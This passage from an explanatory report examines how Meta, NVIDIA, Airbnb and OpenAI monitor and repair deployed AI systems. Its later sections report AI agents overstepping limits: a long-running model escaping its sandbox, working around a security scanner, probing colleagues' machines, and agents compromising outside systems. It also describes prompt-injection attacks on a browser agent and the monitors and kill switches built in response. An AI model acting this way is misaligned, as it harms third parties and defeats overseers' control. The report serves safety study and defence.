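Retraining on the new batch restored accuracy on it without lowering accuracy on older batches, so the old annotations remained useful. The researchers attribute this partly to keeping the annotation guidelines almost unchanged.

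Training prompts go out of date too. Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and one on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

### One annotator or three

Engagement is a matter of taste, so annotators often prefer different replies. To see how much this disagreement matters, the researchers had three people judge each pair of replies in a set taken from user traffic. They then trained reward models on three versions of the labels: only those for pairs on which all three people agreed, all the labels including contradictory ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair.

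Training on the unanimous pairs seemed to achieve nothing when they tested the model against one randomly chosen label per pair, with accuracy going from 59.01% to 59.02%. The same model improved from 66.84% to 70.86% when they tested it on the unanimous pairs. Randomly chosen labels hide progress because even a model that always sides with the majority will be wrong a third of the time on pairs that split two to one.

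Disagreement between labels did much less harm in the training data. Models trained on contradictory or random labels scored 70.59% and 70.96% on the unanimous test, about the same as the model trained on agreed pairs. A team with a fixed budget could therefore buy one label per pair for training and pay for three only in the test set.

The researchers warn that tasks requiring factual accuracy may need stricter agreement. For safety, another difficulty is that a test made only of pairs on which annotators agreed unanimously leaves out disputed cases. Annotators may disagree, for example, about whether a friendly reply to a teenager has become flirtation.

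### What outsiders found

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The document defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the people who built and trained Meta's models. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

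Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, which he said prohibits sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policy inconsistently. The company did not change other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to release the revised document. US senator Josh Hawley complained that Meta had retracted the rules only after they became public, and demanded its records in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025).

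Jeff Horwitz, the reporter, told Tech Policy Press that the document was a reference for employees and contractors who moderate content or train models, so it served as a taxonomy. An annotator who followed it would have passed a romantic reply to a child, and so would an automated grader with the same criteria. More testing would not have helped, because the definition of a failure was wrong. *CharacterFlywheel* does not mention the document, so it is unclear whether the paper's annotators and red team used it.

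Horwitz published a second report the same day about a retiree who never came home after being invited to New York by a Meta chatbot. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford worries that lawmakers will focus on keeping children off chatbots and leave lonely adults with little protection.

Two weeks later, Common Sense Media (2025) published its own tests of Meta AI and its companion characters. The chatbots readily promoted suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and told teenagers that they were real people. According to the group's risk assessment, they also did not reliably help users in a crisis and kept returning to dangerous details from earlier conversations. Like red teaming, these tests do not measure how often the chatbots fail in ordinary use.

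Court documents suggest that Meta's staff had seen some of the risks before the public launch. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) describes messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit against the company. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" and that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Stone said the state had cherry-picked the documents. He pointed out that they also show Zuckerberg's instructions that younger users should not have explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create underage romantic ones.

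If the employee's account is right, parental controls were missing because of a management decision, and better detection would not have changed that. The state's case was about sexual material and propositions to children on Facebook and Instagram, not only chatbots. A jury found against Meta in spring 2026, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026).

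The same case revealed a type of figure that the paper on the fifteen versions leaves out. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness for the state, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) says Meta had not released the product. The 67% is the worst result from tests meant to find failures before release, so it cannot be used as a failure rate for real users. The tests do show that Meta can measure violations of its policies.

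### Later changes for teenagers

Meta first responded to the Reuters report by stopping its chatbots from discussing sensitive topics with teenagers. In October 2025 it announced new parental controls. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until a new version was ready, as The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports. The suspension covers people who gave a teenage birth date and those Meta's software identifies as likely teenagers. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant, Meta AI.

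Suspending access protects teenagers faster than retraining a model, but teenagers whom Meta's software mistakes for adults can still talk to the characters. Social Media Today's *Meta Bans Teen Access to AI Bot Characters* connects the suspension with an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, into the risks of chatbots.

Hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers and asked the rival chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI about suicide, drugs and sex, according to a WIRED investigation that Constantin (2026) summarises in *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots*. If Meta had similar conversations with its own characters before each release, it could find harms that engagement figures do not show.

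The newest measures concern Meta AI. In July 2026, Meta said it would alert parents when a teenager's conversations suggest a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026). Parents who supervise a teenager's account on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram can also see the topics, but not the text, of the teenager's conversations with Meta AI over the past seven days, according to El Destape's *¿Qué le preguntan los jóvenes a la IA?*. The list includes topics on which Meta AI refused to answer. In October 2026, Meta added a topic view to the standalone Meta AI app, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). A parent who sees a topic such as "mental health" learns that a conversation took place but not whether the chatbot answered safely.

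### What an engagement loop can detect

Meta's loop worked well on faults that someone had defined and were visible in the text. For example, the characters often answered Hindi messages in English, partly because the reward model scored English replies higher. Meta collected examples from live traffic and extra comparisons to correct the reward model. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. In the wider results, the share of Hindi messages in Latin letters that got a reply in the right language rose from 44.8% in version 13 to 86.6% in version 15. Meta also reduced endless repetition in live traffic by 57.8%.

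The A/B test also catches changes that people dislike enough to use the product less, which is how Meta caught version 12. It cannot detect harms that users enjoy. A character that encourages a user's delusion or claims to be a real person in love may well keep the user talking, which would make the new version look better than the old one. A week-long test is also too short to detect dependence that builds up over months.

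Rare harms barely change the averages, even when they drive people away. If a failure caused one user in 1,000 to leave, breadth would fall by about 0.1%. The A/B test would not detect that drop, because even the narrowest confidence interval for the eight releases extends more than 0.4 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

Meta removes conversations that fail its safety checks before it samples user traffic for training and offline evaluation. This keeps harmful material out of the training data, but it makes the sample unsuitable for measuring how often harmful conversations occur. Meta would need a separate, unfiltered sample to measure that.

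With such a sample, the same A/B test could measure harm directly, as OpenAI did when it graded conversations from early GPT-5 tests for sycophancy. Suppose each group in Meta's test receives a million replies, and harmful replies rise from 20 to 30 per 100,000. A grader that made no errors would count about 200 harmful replies in one group and 300 in the other. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 22, so the increase would be clear even if breadth and depth had both gone up.

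## Companies that build on a model: two workplace assistants

Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta can all retrain the models behind their chatbots. Many other companies build on a model that someone else trained and have to keep their product working as users, documents and the model change. In October 2025, NVIDIA and Airbnb each published an account of this work for an assistant that their own staff use. Both companies measured the quality of answers rather than their safety, so the two cases are mainly useful as examples of maintaining an assistant.

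### NVIDIA's four-phase cycle

NVInfo AI serves more than 30,000 NVIDIA employees, who ask it about subjects such as benefits, holidays and IT. It answers each question in several steps, and a mistake at any of them can lead to a bad answer. According to *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025), a language model called the router first sends the question to one of seven "experts", each covering certain subjects. The system then rephrases the question for searching, retrieves and ranks documents, and writes an answer with links to its sources.

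The developers organised their loop into four phases: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. IBM had devised this cycle for software that adjusts itself.

Monitoring software records each question, the expert chosen, the rephrased question, the documents found and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It also looks for repeated questions and abandoned sessions. In the first three months after the assistant's release, employees gave 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down.

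In the analysis phase, the developers looked for the step that had caused each failure. The system had sent the question "How many vacation days does NVIDIA Canada have?" to the expert on public holidays instead of the one on company policies. A question about the "RESS planning team" failed because the system interpreted RESS as "Resource" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". After reading 250 complaints by hand, the developers attributed 26 of the 495 complaints (5.25%) to routing and an estimated 3.2% to rephrasing. They did not assign a cause to the other 91.5%. Routing and rephrasing are therefore only the two causes that the developers isolated, although Shukla and colleagues call them the two dominant sources of failure.

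An automated grader helped find the routing errors by flagging 140 cases, of which 32 were real. The researchers say it detected routing errors accurately 77% of the time, but by these counts 77% is the share of its flags that were wrong.

In the planning phase, the developers prepared training data for each repair. For the router, they combined the 32 corrections with 729 other examples and removed duplicates, which left 685. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 60% of these and tested it on the rest. Training raised its accuracy from 14% to 96%, matching the 70-billion-weight model it replaced. It took 0.08 seconds per question, compared with 0.26 for the larger model.

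This result shows a saving in cost and time, but it doesn't show that the router stopped making its old mistakes. If the developers split the data at random, the test set of about 274 questions contained only about 13 of the corrected errors. A router that got all 13 wrong and everything else right would still score 95%.

For rephrasing, the developers gave a larger model four misread questions as examples and had it write 5,000 new ones. On 500 of these, the tuned small model scored 77.5% and the old large model 73.8%. The difference is about 19 questions, which could be due to chance. Together, the two repairs cut about one second from answers that had taken about 12 seconds.

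The execute phase deploys the new models. Shukla and colleagues recommend releasing them to a small group first, watching accuracy, speed and ratings, and preparing a rollback in advance. They do not report the share of thumbs-down ratings after the release. Their only evidence of improvement for users is that the assistant now answers the questions about Canada and RESS.

Privacy rules limited the whole cycle. Company policy restricted storage of complete questions and answers, and staff had to remove personal details from what they kept. Summaries like Clio's would not have preserved the wording the router misread.

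### What silence from users can mean

The assistant received about 2,000 questions a week from 800 people, or about 26,000 in three months, so employees rated about 4.7% of answers and complained about roughly 1.9%. Such low shares are common. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1–3% for the share of users who give thumbs ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, rated 0.6% of replies.

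Based on the ratings alone, the failure rate could be anywhere from 1.9%, if every NVIDIA employee who left no rating received a good answer, to 97%, if they all received bad ones. The share of ratings that were thumbs-down, 40%, is not a reliable estimate either, because people are more likely to rate an answer when they are dissatisfied.

A silent user may be satisfied, may have given up or asked a colleague, or may have believed a wrong answer. The last possibility matters most for safety. The assistant's failures on Canada and RESS were easy to notice because it replied that it could not answer. If it had confidently given the wrong number of vacation days, the employee, like the mother in the pharmacy example, would have had no reason to complain.

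Users' next messages fill part of this gap. In Cider Chat, researchers could assess users' reactions from these messages in about 67% of conversations, compared with 2% for thumbs ratings. But *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls such reactions a noisy training signal. A user may complain because the question was unclear or the model rightly refused. People who believe a wrong answer don't complain in their next message either, so a company still needs experts to check a random sample of unrated answers.

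### Airbnb's support agents as judges

Airbnb got more feedback by asking its customer-support agents to judge the assistant's work while they used it. For each customer message, a language model drafted two replies and a human agent decided what to send. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 agents judged more than 5,000 cases from US-based customers, about 11 per agent per day.

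The agents chose the better draft and said how much better it was, then recorded whether they would use it and why. They also marked which of the model's source documents were relevant and added any missing information.

Human reviewers and a second language model then compared these judgements with what the agent had done. They looked for conflicts, such as an agent who marked a cancellation policy as irrelevant but relied on it in the reply. This check can find careless labels, but it would miss the mistake of an agent who thought an outdated policy still applied, because the agent's judgements and reply would be consistent.

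Airbnb used the judgements to retrain the models that search for documents, rank them and write replies. Software first removed unreliable examples, including 34.5% of those meant for the writing model. Each update took weeks, down from three months under the old method, in which annotators labelled past cases in spreadsheets and a separate tool.

| Score from 0 to 1 | Before | Trained on labels from past cases | Trained on live judgements |
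|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Relevance of the top eight documents | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Match with the sources people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

People preferred the new model's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old model's in 33%. Agents also used the drafts 4.5% more often. However, the test cases came from the same live process as the new training data, which may explain part of the new model's lead over the one trained on past cases.

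When Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on agents' preferences between drafts, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the match with correct sources fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they used only preferred drafts that agents had also adopted, both scores rose above their starting values, to 0.718 and 0.137. Approval alone was an incomplete training target, as it was with GPT-4o's thumbs ratings, even though these judges were trained staff.

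The judgements also took time. After excluding extreme values, the average times for the four steps add up to about ten minutes per case, or nearly two hours a day for 11 cases. Zhao and colleagues say the agents remained as productive as their peers but warn of fatigue over longer periods. Agents could make the first three judgements after the conversation without losing accuracy, but for missing information, agreement with reviewers was 76.5% when agents recorded it immediately and 63.9% when they waited.

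### What a safety version would need

NVIDIA's loop counts a thumbs-down the same way whether the assistant gave the wrong cafeteria menu or the wrong rules for medical leave. A loop for safety testing would first need severity levels based on the worst plausible consequence, not the number of complaints. At Airbnb, a clumsy greeting might be at the lowest level and a disclosed home address in the middle. The top level would include a draft that tells a guest to ignore a carbon monoxide alarm.

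Serious failures also need a faster response than even weekly retraining can provide. Suppose one in 10,000 answers from NVIDIA's assistant were dangerous. At 2,000 questions a week, one would occur about every five weeks, and if one in five affected users reported it, the first report would take 25 weeks on average. That report should immediately reach someone who can switch off the feature, add a filter or restore the earlier version. It should also bypass the software that removes inconsistent examples from the training data, because people may disagree about a dangerous case.

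Each test based on a serious failure needs its own pass mark, because one bad answer barely changes an average. NVIDIA keeps about 300 questions with known answers, on which its assistant averaged 4.2 out of 5 for correctness. If one answer fell from 5 to 1, the average would drop by only 0.013. Developers should also need the safety lead's approval to delete these tests, relax them or train on them.

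Finally, a named person must have the authority to stop a release, with a deputy for absences. Shukla and colleagues recommend clear handoffs between data scientists, engineers and product managers, but handoffs do not establish who decides when these groups disagree. The person who decides should not be responsible for meeting the launch date, and should record the reasons for any release that goes ahead despite a failed test. These measures are in addition to any legal duties to monitor the product or report incidents.

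### When the supplier changes or retires the model

NVIDIA and Airbnb both tuned models with open weights, which they can keep running. A company that rents a model loses access when the supplier retires it. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months' notice for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster change. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail.

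Many developers replace retiring models too late. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software away from retired models, and estimated that developers made 82% of them after the shutdown date. Only 40% of these late changes were clearly repairs, so not all of the software had broken. The figures come from public code, which may differ from the software of large companies. Longer notice seemed to help, since 89% of changes were late for Anthropic's models but only 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Moving off that service required more rewriting, which may also have encouraged developers to plan.

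About 8% of the genuine changes that Kim's reviewers examined involved a silent failure. In one dog-breed app, the code hid the error it got when it called the retired model and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

A replacement model that works can still bring back old faults. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three sets of questions, by 1.9 to 7.3 percentage points. Yet GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on between 5.0% and 8.3% of the questions in each set, meaning its chance of answering correctly was at least 20 points lower. A saved test whose pass rate falls from 90% to 70% will still usually pass a single run, so engineers have to run each test repeatedly and compare the results test by test.

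The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the instruction-following score by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 when the marking ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice such differences, but they could break a program that expects an exact format.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The researchers first rejected models that could not reliably produce the required format. They then compared the remaining models with the old one on correctness, share of "I don't know" answers, speed and style. An automated grader judged correctness, and three people together judged a sample of answers to measure its errors. On Verint's own test set, the grader accepted an estimated 37.5% of wrong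 answers, which the researchers allowed for in their comparison. They chose Qwen3-32B as the main replacement, with an estimated gain in correctness of 9.8 points on that set (90% interval 4.2 to 16.2).

*AI Assurance* (2026) recommends treating a model change as a full release and retesting every step that uses the model. The table combines these practices with the checks a safety version would add.

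| What to test again | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Each step, such as routing, rephrasing and answering | The new model interprets the same instructions differently |
| Output format | Other software cannot read the reply |
| Saved failures, one by one and repeatedly | An old fault returns while the average improves |
| Dangerous requests and similar harmless ones | The model refuses too little or too much |
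| Questions without an answer in the documents | The model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know |
| Filters and tuned components | They suited the old model's behaviour |
| The automated grader, against human labels | It misjudges the new model's answers |

This work can take most of the notice period. At Tursio, another software company, the first migration took a couple of months. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that a fixed routine of testing, correcting instructions and retesting reduced this to a couple of weeks.

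Suppliers can also retire the tools used for testing. Airbnb's helpfulness score relied partly on GPT-4, which OpenAI will shut down on 23 October 2026, according to Kim. On 30 November, OpenAI also plans to close its Evals dashboard and the graders that work with it, so companies that keep their tests there have to move them.

### Repairing failures before they occur

NVIDIA's and Airbnb's loops both start after a failure has reached an employee or a support agent. Chang and colleagues, who also work at NVIDIA, argue that such "reactive" loops should not be the main way to maintain an AI system. Their example is a Tesla that hit a parked fire truck in 2023. They infer that the company fixed that specific situation but not the general problem, because in 2025 a Tesla failed to respond correctly to a parked school bus. The example is weaker than it sounds because the headline they cite for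 the second case describes a car knocking down child-sized dummies, and the two headlines name different driving systems, Autopilot and FSD.

Their alternative begins with a "test space", a map of the conditions a product must handle, which developers base on written requirements instead of past failures. Developers then place each new failure on this map, look for weak areas, and improve each one as a whole with more data or a better training method. For NVIDIA's assistant, the RESS failure would belong under "company abbreviations", and the developers would test every abbreviation in the staff directory. NVIDIA's developers did something similar when they generated 5,000 questions from four examples, but only for rephrasing.

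Chang and colleagues' formulas also predict that group repairs would leave a smaller backlog of known but unrepaired failures. In the earlier example of 1,000 failures in 100 groups, the backlog would peak at about 250 failures with single repairs and about 96 with group repairs. This assumes that developers attempt a repair only when a failure appears, do not try again until that failure or a related one appears, and know which failures belong together. The researchers list finding those groups as an open problem, and they have not tested the method on a real product.

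They accept that urgent failures need an immediate, specific fix, and that their method is less suited to products with vague or changing goals, such as a meme generator meant to make its users' posts go viral.

A more basic objection is that a map drawn from requirements contains only what the people who made it thought of. Few people would have thought to write a requirement against calculator hacking before it appeared in GPT-5.1. Developers can use the map to look for failures similar to a known one, but they still need random samples of real use to find failures the map doesn't include.

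## Agents that use tools: OpenAI's browser agent and its long-running model

The assistants at NVIDIA and Airbnb write answers, and a wrong answer usually does harm only when a person acts on it. An agent is a model that takes actions itself, such as opening web pages, running programs, sending messages or spending money. OpenAI has described two loops for agents. In one, it looks for attacks on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas before outsiders find them. In the other, it stopped its staff from using a model that works unattended for long periods, then restored limited access after building new tests and a monitor.

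### Why agents change the loop

An agent can do harm through a sequence of steps that each look normal. A support agent may need to open a customer's file and send emails, but emailing the file to a stranger leaks data. A grader that checks one action at a time could pass both steps.

Long tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being an unwanted action, a 300-step task has a 26% chance of containing at least one. The per-reply failure rates in the earlier cases would therefore understate the risk of a long task.

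The damage may be complete before anyone reads the log. Anthropic found seven test runs in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems without permission, and each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, the model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Updating the model would not remove the package from those systems. Anthropic found six of the seven runs by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. If each run produced one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of those six.

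Replay is also harder, because it needs a stand-in for the outside systems, as in OpenAI's Codex forecasts, and because the outcome can vary between replays. In another of Anthropic's seven runs, the model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real. When researchers restarted the run from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack. A single run in which an agent stops itself is therefore weak evidence that it will stop the next time.

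### An automated attacker for Atlas

In agent mode, Atlas reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document so that the agent follows them instead of the user's request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop for finding and fixing such weaknesses.

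OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent, rewarding it for successful attacks. The attacker can test a draft attack in a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns its reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the draft and test it again, several times if necessary. It has an advantage over outsiders because it sees the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show them.

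This search found attacks that made the agent carry out harmful tasks over tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox leads the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on successful attacks, giving priority to those that still work, so that the agent learns to ignore planted instructions and continue the user's task. Engineers also study the attack records to improve monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards. By 22 December 2025, OpenAI had given all Atlas users a version of the agent trained this way. If the company detects an attack in real use, it can imitate the method and put it through the same process.

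The post shows that the attacker found serious weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much safer Atlas became, because it gives no success rates for attacks before or after the update. OpenAI does not expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts call the risks "a feature not a bug."

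Limits on what the agent can do therefore remain important. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need, to give it specific tasks, and to check the action when it asks for confirmation before sending an email or buying something. Even if an attack succeeds, an agent that is not logged in to a bank account cannot send money from it.

### GPT-Red and the first published results

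OpenAI published figures for its automated attackers in July 2026. Its *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack a group of other models while they learned to defend themselves. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. If defenders were rewarded only for resisting attacks, they could succeed by refusing to read any email.

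OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that outsiders cannot use it. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections | One sixth as many failures | Best released model four months earlier |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded | Success rates fell over time |
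| One type of attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red | Under 10% succeeded | Over 95% succeeded against GPT-5.1 |
| Several benchmarks of indirect injections in browsing and developer tools | Over 97% correct | Not stated |

OpenAI's post does not define "direct" and "indirect", but an indirect injection usually means one hidden in material that the model reads. That is the danger for Atlas, so the last row is the most relevant to a browser agent, and it is consistent with failures in up to 3% of cases. OpenAI does not give separate results for Atlas.

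Even a success rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, can matter when attacks are easy to repeat. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 2,000 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Most real attackers are probably less skilled than GPT-Red and would succeed less often. But GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI tested it on new scenarios with the same attacker, so an equally skilled attacker with different methods might do better.

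The company also tested whether the model had become safer only by refusing more or doing less. It says normal capabilities were unaffected but gives no figures for refusals.

### What human testers add

In a recreated version of a published red-teaming contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%. OpenAI does not say how many attempts each side made, so it is unclear which was more successful per attempt.

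GPT-Red also succeeded against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

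Human experts can find problems that an automated attacker's scenarios don't cover. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's specialists found two security weaknesses. They first thought the product's other protections made these weaknesses useless to an attacker, but they then combined them with an attack on the agent itself and succeeded about half the time. The combined attack could have let an attacker control the systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

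Each of GPT-Red's scenarios specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as success. Training on these scenarios does little to reward an attacker for looking for ways to combine software flaws with prompt injection, unless someone has included that combination in a scenario. Experts can question the scenario itself, and their findings can become new scenarios for the automated attacker.

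Google faces the same danger with Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) cites earlier work on defences that developers can add around a model. One is "spotlighting", which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Another checks the model's attention patterns for signs of an injection. OpenAI's posts concentrate on training the model itself, although the Atlas loop also improves the safeguards around it. Developers can combine these approaches, and they can change a safeguard outside the model without retraining the model.

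### The model that kept trying

The second loop began with failures during real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concerns an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for another way.

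In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post results on GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the public internet.

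OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub entry, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cited it. The disclosure did little obvious harm, but OpenAI could not reverse it by withdrawing the model.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. After a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the scanner. It openly described this purpose in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. A control that checked individual actions did not detect the problem, although anyone who read the whole record could have recognised it.

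### From the incidents to restored access

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned the failures it had seen into adversarial tests, meant to match the length and variety of real tasks. The company says that improving the model on these tests made it behave more safely in real use, which is the most important check on whether a test is useful. It publishes no figures for the test improvements or for the behaviour in real use.

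OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions, because it had found that its models became worse at this during long tasks. The training helped them keep to the user's wishes for longer.

A new monitor reviews the model's whole sequence of actions as the session unfolds, checking for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a security boundary. It can pause the session and prompt the user to investigate. If the alarm is false, the user can let the model continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

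OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating and rerunning a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that all the ones they missed were low severity. It does not say how many tasks it reran, how many misaligned actions occurred, what share the safeguards caught or how often they raised false alarms.

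The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay, partly because OpenAI could not recreate the original conditions perfectly. Because OpenAI designed the safeguards after these incidents, their success on the same tasks does not show that they would catch a different kind of failure. Microsoft's tests of Phi-3 had the same limit.

In one of the missed actions, the model ran a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. In another, the model explored other active machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI judged both to be of low severity. A loop that rates severity only by what happened could give too little weight to what the model tried to do.

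False alarms matter because the user decides whether to continue. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a serious violation, and the monitor catches every one but also wrongly pauses 2% of harmless sessions. Users would see about 20 false alarms for each real one and could get used to clicking "continue". OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

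The company then restored limited internal access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. It does not report the number of sessions, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

### Pauses and restarts from July to November 2026

On the day OpenAI published that account, it also responded to a more serious incident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI shut down a service used for training on 20 July after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems. The agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the agents were operating with reduced safeguards, and that they communicated through unauthorised channels and entered other organisations' systems.

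*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then decided job by job which could resume under stricter isolation. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

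In the monitoring system the post describes, simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more capable automated investigators, which examine the full sequence. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first warning sign. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

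This rule favours stopping when staff are unsure, but up to an hour can pass before they stop. The long-running model took about an hour to find the weakness in its sandbox.

On 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitor detected this and a person acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should be stopped. Staff shut it down about two and a half hours later.

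OpenAI announced another pause in training hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which the company fixed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, the company also blocked internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

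In November, the company introduced a central stopping system for research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and also stops output if the system itself fails. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that each job must be linked to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe to run. The system can stop a model even if the research program keeps requesting output. It carries out a decision to stop faster, but it cannot resolve confusion about whether to stop.

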